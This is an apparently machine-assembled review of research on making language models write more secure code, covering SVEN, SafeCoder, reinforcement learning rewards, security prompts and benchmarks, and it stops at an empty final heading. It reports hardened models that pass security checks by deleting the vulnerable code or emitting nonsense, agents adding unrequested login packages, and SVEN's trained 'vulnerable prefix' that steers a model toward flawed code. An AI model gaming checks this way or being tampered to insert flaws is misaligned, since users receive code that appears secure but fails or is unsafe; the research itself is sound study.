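# Making language models write and repair code more securely: SVEN, SafeCoder, security prompts, static analysis and vulnerability repair

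## Why models write vulnerable code, and how its security is measured

A large language model can turn a short description, or the first few lines of a file, into a working program. Often the program does what the user asked but also contains a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Since the early 2020s, researchers have looked for ways to make models write fewer vulnerabilities. Hardening means any change to a model, or to how people use it, that has this effect. Whether a hardening method seems to work depends a good deal on how researchers measure security, so the measures need explaining as well as the methods.

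### How a flaw gets into generated code

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up or the output reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The probability of a whole program x of T tokens is the product of the steps:

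P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's weights to make this product large for programs that people have already written. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) gives the usual training loss as −log P(x), the sum of the negative log probabilities the model assigns to each token. This loss doesn't measure security, so predicting a dangerous line that a programmer wrote lowers it just as predicting a safe one does.

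Programmers have written a lot of vulnerable code, and models learn from it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They trained it on Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. They filtered out files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained little ordinary text, which cut the data from 179 gigabytes to 159. None of the filters checked for vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues expected a model trained this way to produce code as similar as possible to its training data, and they found evidence of this. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. This gap was wider in larger models.

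SQL injection shows the problem in two lines. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose a website lets people unsubscribe by entering their email address, and the code deletes the matching row:

```python
query = "DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

For an ordinary address this works. But a visitor can enter `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the joined string becomes:

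```sql
DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1'='1' is true of every row, the database deletes all of them. The input has turned into part of the command. The cure is to hand over the command and the value separately, in what programmers call a parameterised query:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Here the question mark is a placeholder for the value. The database determines the structure of the command without the value, so it treats the hostile string as an address that matches nobody. Both versions pass a test that tries only ordinary addresses, so vulnerable code easily passes normal testing.

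This type of flaw is numbered CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. CWE numbers are different from CVE numbers, which identify individual vulnerabilities in specific products.

### The Copilot study

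Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of the problem in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each with a gap where a naive completion could introduce one particular weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, then discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. They checked these where possible with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, which searches code for flaws without running it, and inspected the rest by hand.

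The study found that 40.73% of the programs were vulnerable. Of the completions that Copilot ranked first, which a hurried user would accept, 39.33% were vulnerable. In the largest group of scenarios, half of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs had the flaw in question.

The scenarios were ones where the flaw was likely, so the 40% does not estimate how much of Copilot's everyday output was vulnerable. But the count was lenient in other respects. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and they gave unfinished completions the benefit of the doubt. They also did not consider whether the code did what the prompt asked, so a program that updated a record instead of deleting it could still count as free of vulnerabilities.

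The study also suggests that models imitate the code around them. Pearce and colleagues took an unsubscribe task much like the one above and varied the text around it. With the plain prompt, 6 of 25 completions allowed SQL injection. When the file already contained another function with a safe query, 0 of 18 did, compared with 17 of 18 when that function was vulnerable. The samples are small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and it is what one would expect of a model that continues the text it is given. When a comment said that an SQL injection had been fixed, 12 of 25 completions were vulnerable, though the increase over the plain prompt could be noise. For storing passwords, Copilot kept suggesting MD5, a scrambling function that was once acceptable but no longer is, presumably because so much old code still uses it.

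Although models have improved greatly since then, the best of six coding agents that Wu, Ge and colleagues tested in late 2026 for their *Last Secure Code Benchmark* wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. Every agent passed the functional tests on at least 73.6% of tasks.

Developers can make a model's code more secure by training the model further, guiding it as it writes, or repairing the code afterwards. Further training makes secure code the more probable continuation. Guidance leaves the model unchanged, and can be a sentence in the prompt that asks for secure code or a static analyzer's findings that the model uses to revise its code. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, proposed a stricter form of guidance, in which the procedure that picks the tokens must include certain elements in the program, such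 as a check that an array index is in range. Unlike the other two approaches, repair requires somebody to know already that the program is unsafe, as He and Vechev point out.

### Counting secure programs and working programs

He and Vechev judged their hardening method by its security rate. For each task, they sampled 25 programs, dropped duplicates and any that did not compile or parse, and ran a CodeQL query written for the weakness being tested. The security rate is the share of the remaining programs in which the query finds no vulnerability. Those remaining programs can include code that compiles but does the wrong thing.

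Function has its own standard measure, pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes all the functional tests. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore generated a larger number n for each problem, counted the c programs that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 2, it is 21/45, so pass@2 for that problem is about 0.53. Averaging over the problems gives the reported score. With k = 1 the formula comes down to c/n, the plain share of programs that work.

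Chen and colleagues published pass@k together with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that became the usual test of whether hardening had damaged a model. Its problems are small exercises, such as adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and involve no database or input from untrusted users. A model could therefore keep its HumanEval score while becoming useless at the tasks where security matters. A separate security benchmark would miss this too, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities.

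Fu and colleagues argued that security scores of this kind give "a false sense of security", and proposed running the functional tests and the security check on the same program. The resulting secure-and-correct rate is the share of all generated programs that pass both. They call it secure-pass@1, and like pass@k, it extends to larger k.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A model writes 100 programs for a set of security-sensitive tasks before hardening and another 100 for the same tasks afterward.

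| Invented example | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 100 | 100 |
| Compile | 90 | 90 |
| Compile, and the checker finds no vulnerability | 54 | 81 |
| Pass the functional tests | 45 | 25 |
| Pass the functional tests and the security check | 25 | 22 |
| Security rate | 54/90 = 60% | 81/90 = 90% |
| Secure-and-correct rate | 25/100 = 25% | 22/100 = 22% |

Hardening greatly improves the security rate, raising the number of clean programs from 54 to 81. But 29 of the original 54 did not work, and 59 of the 81 do not. The number of programs that are both secure and correct therefore falls from 25 to 22, so a user is slightly less likely to get one that is fit to use.

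Hardening does, however, cut the number of programs that work but are vulnerable from 20 to 3. These are the dangerous ones, because they pass their tests and go into use. Fu and colleagues also measure the share of correct programs that are secure, which in the example rises from 25/45 (56%) to 22/25 (88%). That measure suits someone who tests every program and can discard most of them. The secure-and-correct rate is the better measure of how often a model delivers what was wanted.

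### Static analyzers and live attacks

Each of these security figures includes the errors of the checker that produced it. A static analyzer such as CodeQL builds a graph of the program and searches it for patterns that experts have described. This is quick, needs no task-specific tests, and can in principle cover paths through the program that tests miss. But because the patterns describe how code is written, the analyzer can miss the same flaw in a slightly different form or flag a safe program, as Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) showed with CodeQL in *CWEVAL*.

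Peng and colleagues instead test security by running the program and checking what happens. Their benchmark, CWEval, has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWEs. To catch code that an attacker could stall, the security test feeds it a hostile input and sets a time limit. To catch reads and writes outside an array in C, it compiles the program with a tool that reports illegal memory access as the program runs. For SQL injection, it checks whether the data are still intact. The task descriptions specify the desired function in detail but never mention security, to imitate a user who isn't thinking about it.

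Each task also comes with a reference solution that passes all the tests and at least one that passes the functional tests but fails the security tests. Together they show that working code for the task can be insecure, and that it can be made secure without losing functionality. With a single attempt per task, GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, produced working code 80.8% of the time and code that was both working and secure 50.2% of the time.

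CWEval's tasks are single functions. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, including He and Vechev, 2025) has models write whole backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers requests from anyone who sends them. It pairs each of 28 scenarios, such as a forum, a shopping cart or a calculator, with each of 14 frameworks (ready-made toolkits for building servers) spanning six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. In each task, the model receives a formal specification of the requests the server must handle and writes the complete application.

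The benchmark software then starts the application in an isolated container and runs functional tests, which check the answers to legitimate requests, and exploits written by security experts. In the calculator example, the shortest way to compute a sum that arrives as text is to pass it to the language's `eval` function, which runs the text as code. A server built this way correctly returns 5 for 3 + 4 − 2, but it also runs program code sent in place of a sum. Other attacks request files outside the permitted folder, and some checks open the application's database afterwards to see whether it stores passwords in a form that a thief could recover. The attacks in each scenario cover 3.3 different CWEs on average. The tests and exploits use only requests and stored data, so the same ones work for all 14 frameworks.

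Vero and colleagues tested 11 models, the strongest available in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rate of applications that were both correct and secure, at 37%. OpenAI's o1 produced the most working applications, at 62%, but only 31% of all its applications were both working and secure, so attacks succeeded against half of its working servers. The proportion was roughly the same for the other models.

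Vero and colleagues also compared static analysis with exploits on the 237 working applications that o1 had written. Snyk Code, a commercial static analyzer, missed 64 applications that the exploits had broken. It also flagged 25 that the exploits had not broken. They checked these by hand and judged 16 to be false alarms and 2 to concern limits on the number of requests, which other software often enforces. The other 7 had real flaws that the attacks had failed to trigger. A successful attack proves that an application is vulnerable, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is secure, so the 37% is an upper bound.

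## Training the model: SVEN, SafeCoder and what retests found

Researchers who train models to write safer code usually compare their methods with SVEN and SafeCoder, both from ETH Zurich. Both methods train models on pairs of programs, one from before and one from after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. In their developers' tests, both raised the share of generated code that was secure to about 90%. But those tests measured functionality on separate, simpler problems. When other researchers checked security and functionality on the same tasks, models trained with these methods usually did worse than the originals.

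### SVEN: a frozen model with a trained prefix

He and Vechev wanted to harden a model without changing its weights, since retraining a large model is expensive and good examples of security fixes are scarce. For each token it reads, a model computes a set of vectors called a hidden state, and it uses the hidden states of all earlier tokens to predict the next one. Before the first token of the prompt, SVEN adds a prefix, a short sequence of extra vectors in the same form as hidden states. These vectors don't correspond to any words, so training can set them to whatever values work best, and they influence every later prediction. They add only about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

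SVEN trains two prefixes together, one that steers the model toward secure code and one that steers it toward vulnerable code. A user needs only the secure prefix to harden a model. The vulnerable prefix provides a contrast during training and shows how much damage someone could do by tampering with a model.

One training pair is a Python function that turns stored text into a web page. The fix changed a single line:

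```python
content = await self.content                     # before
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)  # after
```

If a malicious user's text contains a script, the old version passes it on to other people's browsers, which run it. This is cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The call to `markupsafe.escape` turns the script into harmless text. The rest of the function is the same in both versions, so only this line affects security.

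SVEN records the difference in a mask, a list with a one for each token marked as changed and a zero for every other token. The ones cover only the changed characters in secure programs, but the whole changed line in vulnerable programs. SVEN marks the whole line there because a fix like this one only adds characters, so a character-by-character comparison would find nothing to mark in the old version.

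The loss that training minimises has three parts:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

Let c be the program's label (secure or vulnerable), c′ the opposite label, and m_t the mask value of token x_t. P(x_t | c) is the probability of that token, given the tokens before it, when the prefix for c is in place, and P(x_t) is its probability with no prefix. Summing over all tokens, the parts are:

L_LM = −Σ m_t · log P(x_t | c)

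L_CT = −Σ m_t · log [ P(x_t | c) / (P(x_t | c) + P(x_t | c′)) ]

L_KL = Σ (1 − m_t) · KL( P(· | c) ‖ P(·) )

L_LM is the usual training loss, computed only on the changed tokens. It trains the secure prefix to make the call to `escape` more likely and the vulnerable prefix to make the unescaped line more likely.

L_CT, the contrastive loss, covers the same tokens and trains the two prefixes to give them different probabilities. If the secure prefix gives a token from the fix a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.2, the fraction in square brackets is 0.75, and training pushes it toward 1. But probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would also give 0.75, so SVEN still needs L_LM to make the token likely.

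L_KL applies to the unchanged tokens. It penalizes differences between the model's predictions with and without the prefix, to reduce the prefix's interference with ordinary code. It measures these differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance between security and functionality. He and Vechev mainly tested CodeGen, a family of open code models. In the version with 2.7 billion parameters, raising w_CT above 4 damaged functionality, while raising w_KL above 1.6 protected functionality but weakened security. They therefore set w_CT to 4 and w_KL to 1.6.

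For training data, He and Vechev took candidate fixes from three existing collections and checked them by hand. One collection listed a change as a security fix because its description contained the words "path" and "fix", but the change only renamed a directory. They kept 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in Python, C and C++, covering nine CWEs. Training on the unchecked collections instead, with about 19 times as many pairs, made both security and functionality worse.

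They tested the result on 18 scenarios adapted from the Copilot study, covering the same nine CWEs. The secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. On HumanEval, pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7% with the secure prefix. The hardened model therefore solves about a sixth fewer problems on its first attempt, though He and Vechev considered the drop minor. With 100 attempts the difference almost disappears (41.6% against 41.0%), so the model can still find most of the solutions, but less reliably.

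SVEN helped less with weaknesses outside its training data. The security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four other CWEs, and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen, where it barely changed in most scenarios.

### SafeCoder: security as part of instruction tuning

Most people now use models that have gone through instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests. Instruction tuning alone does little for security, and raised the security rate of StarCoder-1B, a small open code model, only from 55.6% to 62.9%. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, therefore mixed security examples into the tuning data. Their method, SafeCoder, changes the model itself, unlike SVEN.

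Each security example consists of a request, a secure program and a vulnerable program. In one, the request is for a Python function that generates an RSA key, which is used in encryption. The secure program makes a key of 2048 bits and the vulnerable one a key of 1024 bits, which is too short (CWE-326). As in SVEN, masks pick out the tokens that differ. SafeCoder applies one loss to the secure program and another to the vulnerable one:

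L_sec = −Σ m_t · log P(secure token t)

L_vul = −Σ m_t · log(1 − P(vulnerable token t))

L_sec is the familiar loss on changed tokens. L_vul is an unlikelihood loss, which is large when the model gives a high probability to a token it should avoid. Suppose the key size is a single token and the model initially gives 1024 a probability of 0.6. L_vul is then −log(1 − 0.6), or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. If training lowers the probability to 0.05, L_vul falls to −log(0.95), or about 0.05. At the same time, L_sec trains the model to make 2048 more likely. Unlike SVEN's contrastive loss, which needs a vulnerable prefix for comparison, L_vul needs only the model being trained.

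At each training step, SafeCoder draws an example at random from the combined data. It applies the usual loss to the whole answer for an ordinary example, and L_sec + L_vul for a security example. Ordinary examples outnumber security examples 5 to 1 or 12 to 1, depending on the dataset. They serve the same purpose as L_KL in SVEN, but they train the model on good answers instead of penalizing it for departing from its old predictions.

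He and colleagues automated the search for fixes because checking them by hand would have been too slow for the range of weaknesses they wanted to cover. They started with over 145 million changes to public GitHub projects. Keyword searches and a size limit of 40 lines and two files left about 150,000. CodeQL analyzed 25,000 of these and failed on the rest, mostly because of missing libraries. In 1,211 cases it found a vulnerability before the change and none afterward. After removing some examples of over-represented types and cleaning the data, they had 465 samples, covering 23 CWEs and six programming languages. They told GPT-4 to write a request for each sample without mentioning security. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268.

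In tests on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 60 scenarios, SafeCoder brought the security rate to between 89% and 93%, compared with 59% to 70% for the same models after ordinary instruction tuning. HumanEval pass@1 fell by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points for all six, while scores on another set of simple Python problems mostly held steady.

These security rates depend on CodeQL, which both selected the new training examples and judged the results, so a flaw that it cannot detect would go unnoticed both times. The 42 scenarios that He and colleagues added to SVEN's 18 also cover the same combinations of CWE and language as the new training data.

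They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. StarCoder-1B's security rate fell from 92.1% to 74.1% without the 465 new samples, to 79.9% without the masks, and to 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss. The unlikelihood loss mattered more for Phi-2, a general-purpose model from Microsoft, whose rate fell from 90.9% to 79.0% without it.

He and colleagues also trained two of the models with SVEN's losses on the same data, trying eight values of w_KL between 0.2 and 25.6. With these losses, the more secure models were less functional, whereas SafeCoder did well on both measures. For a fair comparison, they let SVEN change all of each model's weights, so the comparison tests SVEN's losses but not its use of a prefix.

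SafeCoder hardly helped with CWEs outside its training data. Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, but two of the other three models changed by about a point or less, and StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. Models trained this way seem to learn particular fixes more than how to write secure code in general.

### Testing security and functionality on the same tasks

Dai, Xu and Tao ran the first large retest in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), whose final version appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026). Besides SVEN and SafeCoder, they tested two methods that don't change the model's weights. The first, which they call CodeGuard+, combines the constrained decoding of Fu and colleagues with security hints in the prompt. The second, PromSec, scans the generated code for flaws, repairs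 it with a separate neural network, and has the language model write a new prompt based on the repaired code. It repeats these steps until the scanner finds no flaws.

Dai and colleagues used two sets of Python tasks, 1,140 from BigCodeBench and 1,201 from SecCodePLT. BigCodeBench comes with functional tests. For SecCodePLT, they created tests by having a language model generate inputs and recording what the reference solution returned. They applied the methods to five open models, and also applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They counted a program as secure only if none of three static analyzers (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) found a vulnerability.

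Using three analyzers mattered because CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure, even those from unhardened models. For Qwen2.5-Coder hardened with SafeCoder, it gave a security rate of 98.8% on BigCodeBench, while Bandit gave 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. To see which was most accurate, Dai and colleagues manually checked a sample of programs from a model hardened with SVEN. Of the 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL missed 19, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12. Two large language models that they tried as judges caught nearly all of them, but one also flagged 18 of the 21 safe programs and the other flagged every program. The sample is small, but CodeQL's misses cast doubt on any security rate based on CodeQL alone, including those that SVEN's and SafeCoder's developers reported.

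On BigCodeBench, every method except CodeGuard+ clearly lowered the secure-and-correct rate, the share of programs that were secure and also passed their functional tests. PromSec more than halved it for two models. With GPT-3.5, the model that PromSec's developers had used, PromSec raised the security rate measured by Bandit from 75% to 85%, but lowered the share of programs passing all tests from 51% to 32% and the secure-and-correct rate from 32% to 24%. CodeGuard+ did better than the original model in some cases, but Dai and colleagues had chosen its constraints using the flaws that the analyzers had found in the original model's code, which a developer would not know in advance.

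Many programs became "secure" because the risky code was gone. Dai and colleagues looked at tasks where DeepSeek-Coder, another open model, had originally written working but vulnerable code. SVEN turned 47% of these programs into ones that had no detected flaw but didn't work. In about three quarters of these 69 non-working programs, the model had left out the code related to the vulnerability. The same was true of 92% of 63 programs for PromSec. Some of the remaining programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

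SVEN also broke 59% of DeepSeek-Coder's programs that had been both secure and correct, and SafeCoder broke 28%. These programs had no detected vulnerability to remove, so the hardening must have damaged the model's general ability to write code.

The study has limits that favour the original models. The open models were small and mostly old, and all the tasks were in Python. SVEN's Python training data covers only four CWEs, so it is unlikely to prevent most of the flaws these analyzers look for. That could explain why security improved so little, but not why working programs broke. Poor settings could explain some of the breakage, since He and Vechev found that different models need different values of w_KL. Even so, a method that needs careful adjustment for each model is less useful in practice than its original results suggest.

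*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found that altering prompts also lowered the security rate, by up to 13 percentage points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder. He and Vechev had reported that SVEN kept a security rate of 100% through 16 small changes to a prompt, but all 16 were variants of one SQL injection task. SVEN was likely to be most robust on SQL injection, which accounts for a quarter of its training programs.

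### Rewarding security and functionality together

SVEN and SafeCoder train a model to predict existing programs, and never check whether the model's own programs work. Reinforcement learning can include that check. The model writes programs, other software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) takes the most direct approach by making security part of the reward, which is 0.6 times a functionality score based on tests plus 0.4 times a security score based on Bandit's findings. But in the pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any program, so every program got the full security score and the pilot couldn't show whether rewarding security helps.

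In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) developed SecCoderX. They used a language model to write 24,000 programming tasks likely to lead to particular vulnerabilities, covering 24 CWEs and five languages. They considered static analyzers too slow and limited to score the answers, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do it. Given a program and a CWE to look for, the model reasons about the code and predicts whether it has that flaw. On four benchmarks it caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, but about four in ten of its alarms were false.

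Writing functional tests for 24,000 tasks would have been expensive, so the reward instead favours programs that resemble what the model wrote before training. It combines four numbers:

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

A correctly formatted answer gets r_fmt = 1, and a program that the judge rates as secure gets r_vul = 2. Both are otherwise 0. The length score r_len is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The score r_ast measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

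A correctly formatted program of similar length to the old one, with r_ast = 0.8, earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 · 1 · 1.8 = 7.6 if the judge considers it secure and only 2 if not. An almost empty program with r_ast = 0 may well be secure, but it earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. The reward therefore discourages the deletions that Dai and colleagues found. But it does not test whether the program works, and it encourages the model to stay close to the old program even if that program was wrong.

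Wu and colleagues tested SecCoderX on CWEval, the benchmark of Peng and colleagues that runs the code, and on CyberSecEval, where a language model judged functionality. They compared it with SafeCoder and ProSec, which trains a model to prefer fixed code over vulnerable code. Their main measure, the effective safety rate, is like the secure-and-correct rate but gives partial credit to secure programs that only partly work. These are the averages over the two benchmarks:

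| Model | Original | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

Models trained with SafeCoder again did worse than the original models, this time in five programming languages. On CWEval alone, SafeCoder cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate from 32.9% to 16.0%. However, the original models had already been instruction-tuned, and He and colleagues did not design SafeCoder for that case.

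SecCoderX beat the original models by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 10% of their scores. The gain is less certain on CWEval, which runs tests to check whether the code works. Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 3.9 points there for the smaller Qwen model and 1.4 for the larger, but a loss of 0.9 for CodeLlama. CWEval has only 119 tasks, so 1.4 points is less than two tasks.

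## Security prompts and static analysis while the code is written

Most developers use models through a company's service and cannot retrain them, but they can change the model's input. They can add a security reminder (a sentence asking for secure code), name the weaknesses to avoid, ask the model to criticise and revise its own work, or give it a static analyzer's findings. With recent models, a one-sentence reminder can nearly double the share of code that is both secure and correct, though most of the code is still insecure or incorrect. Giving the model analyzer findings helps less reliably and can lead it to break working programs.

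### Security reminders

When He and Vechev tried to steer CodeGen-2.7B with a text comment instead of SVEN's prefix, the comment gave them no control over the security of the generated code. CodeGen had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) tested security reminders on three instruction-following OpenAI models. They used 202 Python tasks, each likely to lead to a particular CWE, and generated ten programs per task for each prompt. They counted a program as vulnerable only if both CodeQL and Semgrep, another static analyzer, found the expected CWE. The best reminder described the model as "a developer who is very security-aware and avoids weaknesses in the code". It cut the share of vulnerable programs by 56% for GPT-4o and by 47% for the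 smaller GPT-4o-mini. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, it raised the share by 8%, and other reminders raised it by up to 31%.

The 56% is a relative reduction, from 7.43% of GPT-4o's programs to 3.27%. Both figures are low partly because a program counted as vulnerable only if both analyzers flagged it. Even when Bruni and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include the flaw on purpose, both analyzers found it in only 18.76% of programs. GPT-4o may have failed to write some of the flaws, but the analyzers probably missed many too.

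The Last Secure Code Benchmark by Wu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. It tests coding agents, which are models that can read and edit files and run commands on their own. Its 150 scenarios come from real vulnerabilities. In each, the agent must write the missing code from a description that doesn't mention security. Each scenario has three versions, in which the agent fills in the affected functions, writes whole files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether an attack on the original flaw succeeds.

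The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored the 25.1% mentioned earlier without a security reminder. Wu and colleagues reran four of the other models on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for working code with no plausible vulnerabilities. The secure-and-correct rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. The share of working programs changed by at most 2.5 percentage points for these three. The secure-and-correct rate rose by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote the fewest working programs.

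Three of the models could therefore avoid many flaws, but often didn't without a security reminder in the prompt. With the reminder, they reached about 50% on memory safety and on the handling of file paths, where the defence is often a check in the code being written. They did far worse at keeping a server from revealing private data or sending requests to addresses an attacker chooses. To prevent these flaws, a programmer has to decide which data and addresses to allow, and the task descriptions don't include that information.

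In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found a much smaller effect. They gave 50 tasks to five models and checked the programs with COBALT, a tool from their own company. Security instructions reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% and hardly affected flaws in memory allocation. A typical example is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n numbers of 4 bytes each. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program then reserves only 4 bytes for more than a billion numbers.

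COBALT's calculation assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most computers now use 64-bit sizes, and this product would not wrap around in 64 bits. COBALT also based 72 of its 162 original findings on code patterns alone, without calculating an input that triggers the flaw. Both choices may have inflated the vulnerability rates.

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested adding a paragraph of security requirements to the prompt, including parameterised queries, strong password hashing and secure cookies. Two coding agents each built 100 web applications with the paragraph and 100 without it. Security scanners reported an average of 20.1 findings per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it. Most of the improvement was in settings such as cookie options and the security headers that a server sends to browsers. High-severity findings in the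 applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

But the agents often treated the requirements as features to build, and added login or session software even to applications that had no users. On average, applications directly installed about twice as many outside packages, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. The number of warnings depended heavily on which packages the agents chose. Among the Node.js applications that added password, session or database packages, the 12 that used only versions that avoid a complicated installation process had no such warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Andročec checked that the applications started, but did not test all their functions or confirm that any finding was exploitable.

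These results look more contradictory than they are, because the studies measured different things:

| Study | Measure | Without security prompt | With security prompt | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruni and colleagues, GPT-4o | Programs that two analyzers flag | 7.43% | 3.27% | −4.2 points | −56% |
| Blain and Noiseux, five models | Programs that COBALT flags | 64.8% | 60.8% | −4.0 points | −6% |
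| Andročec, two agents | Scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 | −6.6 findings | −33% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Secure-and-correct programs | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 points | +87% |

The reductions of 56% and 6% both amount to about four programs in every hundred. The starting rates differ so much partly because the checkers look for different flaws. Blain and Noiseux ran CodeQL on 90 programs for which COBALT had calculated an input that triggers a flaw, and CodeQL flagged none of them.

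The effect of a reminder also depends on the model. Reminders made GPT-3.5-turbo's code worse and GPT-4o's better, and on BaxBench a general reminder helped reasoning models but not others. Of the four studies in the table, only Wu and colleagues' study tested function and security on the same programs, so it is the best evidence that a reminder produces more code that both works and is secure.

### CWE hints and self-criticism

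A general security reminder can work better than a more specific prompt. When Bruni and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini which weaknesses to avoid in each task, its share of vulnerable programs fell by 28%, compared with 47% for their best general reminder.

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had models write their own hints before writing the code. This reduced vulnerable output by 12.4% for GPT-4o but only 1.9% on average across all models, and some smaller models did slightly worse. The hints worked best when they named the right weakness, explained how it could arise in the task and described how to avoid it.

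Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested CWE hints on larger tasks. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 requests for new features in real Python projects, and all of them are features that human programmers had once written with a vulnerability. The agent was SWE-agent, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Its ordinary prompt already included a general security reminder, so the experiment shows what a hint adds to one:

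| Prompt | Correct | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first chooses the likely CWEs | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the actual CWE | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the actual CWE in the prompt raised the number of secure and correct solutions from 22 to 28. Letting the agent choose the CWEs raised it to 27, but the agent produced 13 fewer working solutions overall. It chose about seven CWEs per task, although usually only one applied, and still often missed the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have focused on security and neglected other requirements. Even when the prompt named the exact weakness, the agent produced working but vulnerable code for 40% of the tasks.

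Self-criticism takes two more prompts, one for the model to review its code for security problems and one to revise the code using that review. In tests by Bruni and colleagues, one round cut GPT-4o's share of vulnerable programs by 64.7%, from 7.43% to 2.62%. The share fell to 2.33% when the initial code was written with the best reminder. For GPT-3.5-turbo, one round cut the share by 24.5%.

Revision can damage working code, however. On HumanEval, one round lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 from 86.8% to 76.7%, whereas the best reminder alone left it almost unchanged. The analyzers had found no vulnerabilities in the HumanEval programs, so the revisions had no measured security benefit.

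Blain and Noiseux also asked models to review programs the models had written earlier, and the models recognised the vulnerability in 70 of 89. All 89 programs were vulnerable according to COBALT, so the test does not measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

### Insecure code already in the project

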